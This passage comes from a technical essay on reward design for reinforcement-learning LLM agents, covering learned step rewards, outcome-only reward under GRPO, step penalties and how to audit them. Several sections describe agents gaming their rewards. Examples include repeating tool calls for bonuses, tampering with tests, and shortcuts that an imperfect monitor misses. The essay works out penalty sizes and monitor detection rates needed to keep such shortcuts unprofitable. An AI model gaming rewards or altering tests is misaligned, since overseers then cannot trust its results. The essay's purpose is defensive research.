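where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the agent's previous policy and β is a scaling factor. An action that the second model considers more probable than the old policy did receives a positive reward.

In an ideal case, this is potential-based shaping. If the environment is deterministic and π_φ is the best policy for some underlying reward r, subject to a penalty for moving away from π_old, the expression equals

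r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value of a state under that objective. As with other potentials, the V terms don't affect how attempts at the same task rank.

The method in the paper is further from the theorem because the second model is only an approximation and the algorithm normalizes its step rewards separately before adding them to the outcome advantage. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero but the normalized step rewards still drive the update. Small errors in the learned rewards could therefore have a large effect, much as a small step penalty does under GRPO.

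Over three random seeds, the learned rewards still raised RLOO's success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual version of Sokoban. Episodes also became shorter during training, although the main reward had no fixed step penalty.

An ablation with one seed compared several step rewards in visual Sokoban. Outcome reward alone reached 85.9%, and the environment's own step rewards reached 87.5%. The learned rewards reached 93.0% when kept separate from the outcome reward and 88.3% when added to it, so separating the two signals helped here too.

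Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the environment's step rewards as "raw step penalties", but the 87.5% result is weak evidence about a fixed penalty. Their formula subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group, so an equal penalty on every step would cancel out. Only differences between steps, such as a reward for pushing a box onto a target, would remain. The gain is also small, at 1.6 percentage points.

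### The case for outcome reward alone

Every intermediate reward gives the agent a way to score without succeeding. Srinivasan's agent repeated suitable tool calls because each one earned a bonus. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each test it passes may write code that handles the easy tests but can't be extended to the rest. A designer can limit the damage by rewarding each milestone only once and keeping the total well below the reward for success. Rewarding only the outcome removes these opportunities, although an agent may still guess or tamper with the test.

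Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards often fail because researchers make too few attempts at each task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When the reward depends only on success, GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both successful and failed attempts. For a task with a 5% success rate, the chance of getting such a group is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32.

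Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The model attempted each task 32 times per update, and an attempt scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Success on the standard test set rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, success reached 77.7%. They did one training run per reward and call the difference suggestive, so the safer conclusion is that partial credit wasn't necessary here.

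Reducing the number of attempts to 8 lowered success to 63.1%. This fits their explanation, but the agent also trained on a quarter as many episodes, and they didn't run a comparison with equal compute. The full run used 259,200 episodes and about 2,690 GPU-hours, so using outcome reward alone can be simple but still require a lot of compute.

In the same experiment, episodes became shorter during training even though the reward didn't depend on length. Averaging the loss within each episode, which gives short successes more weight, lowered success from 79.5% to 74.1%. Allowing the trained agent more text and 100 turns instead of 50 raised its success on a harder test set from 54.6% to 66.1%. An agent that had learned to stop early might have made less use of the extra turns, but nobody has tested this.

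The apparent conflict with the SWE-Gym and Wikipedia results may come from differences in how well the models scored before training. Outcome reward alone failed in the two tasks where the untrained model scored below 5%, but worked in AppWorld and visual Sokoban, where the untrained model scored 22.8% and 14.1%. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and algorithms, so this explanation is a hypothesis. It suggests that if the model sometimes succeeds, more attempts or easier tasks are worth trying before adding rewards.

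Even Pu and colleagues used a conditional penalty when they applied their method to software repair. An episode that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch scored −0.2, while a wrong patch scored 0 and a correct one 1. If an agent that keeps working will either succeed or run out of time, and its chance of success is below one in six, it therefore scores better on average by submitting a wrong patch. The model's success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, but there was no run without the penalty for comparison, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped. They limit their claim to tasks in which the agent runs code and a program can check the result.

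### How large must a penalty for a shortcut be?

Designers can also penalize shortcuts directly, but if the penalty is too small, taking the shortcut still scores better than failing honestly. Suppose passing the tests gives 10, an honest failure gives 0, and the designer deducts 5 when a monitor detects that the agent altered the tests. A detected shortcut then still scores 5. If the other attempts in a GRPO group fail honestly, the update reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it would a genuine success. An honest failure scores higher only if the deduction exceeds 10.

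A step penalty increases the deduction required. At 0.1 per step, an honest failure after 20 steps returns −2. A shortcut that takes 3 steps returns 9.7 before the deduction, so even a deduction of 11 leaves it at −1.3. In general, the deduction P must satisfy

P > R + c(T_h − T_s)

where T_h is the number of steps in the honest failure and T_s the number in the shortcut. In this example, P must be greater than 11.7.

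If the monitor misses some shortcuts, the designer has to divide that figure by the detection rate. The automated judge in the study by Ren and colleagues found 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified, so the deduction would have to exceed 19.2 to make the average shortcut score below the honest failure. But the judge also flagged about 17% of the solutions that experts had accepted, so a deduction of 19.2 would lower the average return of an honest success by about 3. A better monitor may therefore be more useful than a larger penalty.

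### Choosing and auditing a step penalty

The first calculation is the untrained model's stopping threshold, the success rate below which it would score better by giving up than by continuing. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and about 12 steps remain once it has understood the task. A penalty of 0.01 per step puts the threshold at 12%, so the model would score better by giving up. A penalty of 0.002 lowers the threshold to 2.4%. With that smaller penalty and a limit of 30 steps, the policy with the highest return could lose at most 6 percentage points of success by finishing faster.

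GRPO rescales even a tiny penalty when every attempt in a group fails, so if such groups are common, it is safer to penalize steps only in successful attempts or to discount the success reward. The designer could also train without a penalty until the agent succeeds fairly often and then add one.

The next step is to train with and without the penalty, keeping the prompt, tasks, step limit and random seeds the same. A third version that penalizes steps only in successful episodes would show whether penalizing failures has any further effect. Several seeds are essential, because changing the seed alone made a noticeable difference in Wang's ALFWorld runs. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five takes about 6 runs per version, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 17.

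Average episode length can be a misleading way to compare agents that solve different tasks. Suppose one agent solves 50 easy tasks in 5 steps each and 50 hard ones in 15. If the penalty leads it to abandon the hard tasks, its successes average 5 steps instead of 10, though it is no faster on any task. The designer should compare lengths on tasks that both agents solve, and record separately how long failures last and how often the agent stops before the limit.

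The designer needs to count invalid actions and information-gathering actions separately. A fall in invalid or repeated commands suggests that the agent is wasting less effort. But if it searches fewer new places, opens fewer new documents or runs fewer new tests, it may have stopped looking for information, especially if success also falls on tasks where the necessary information is hard to find. With a per-turn penalty, the designer also needs to count actions per turn.

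The evaluation should also include the ambiguous requests and broader software tests discussed earlier. If the penalized agent matches the other on ordinary tasks but asks fewer necessary questions or leaves more faults, the designer should reduce the penalty or exempt questions and checks from it, and repeat the comparison.
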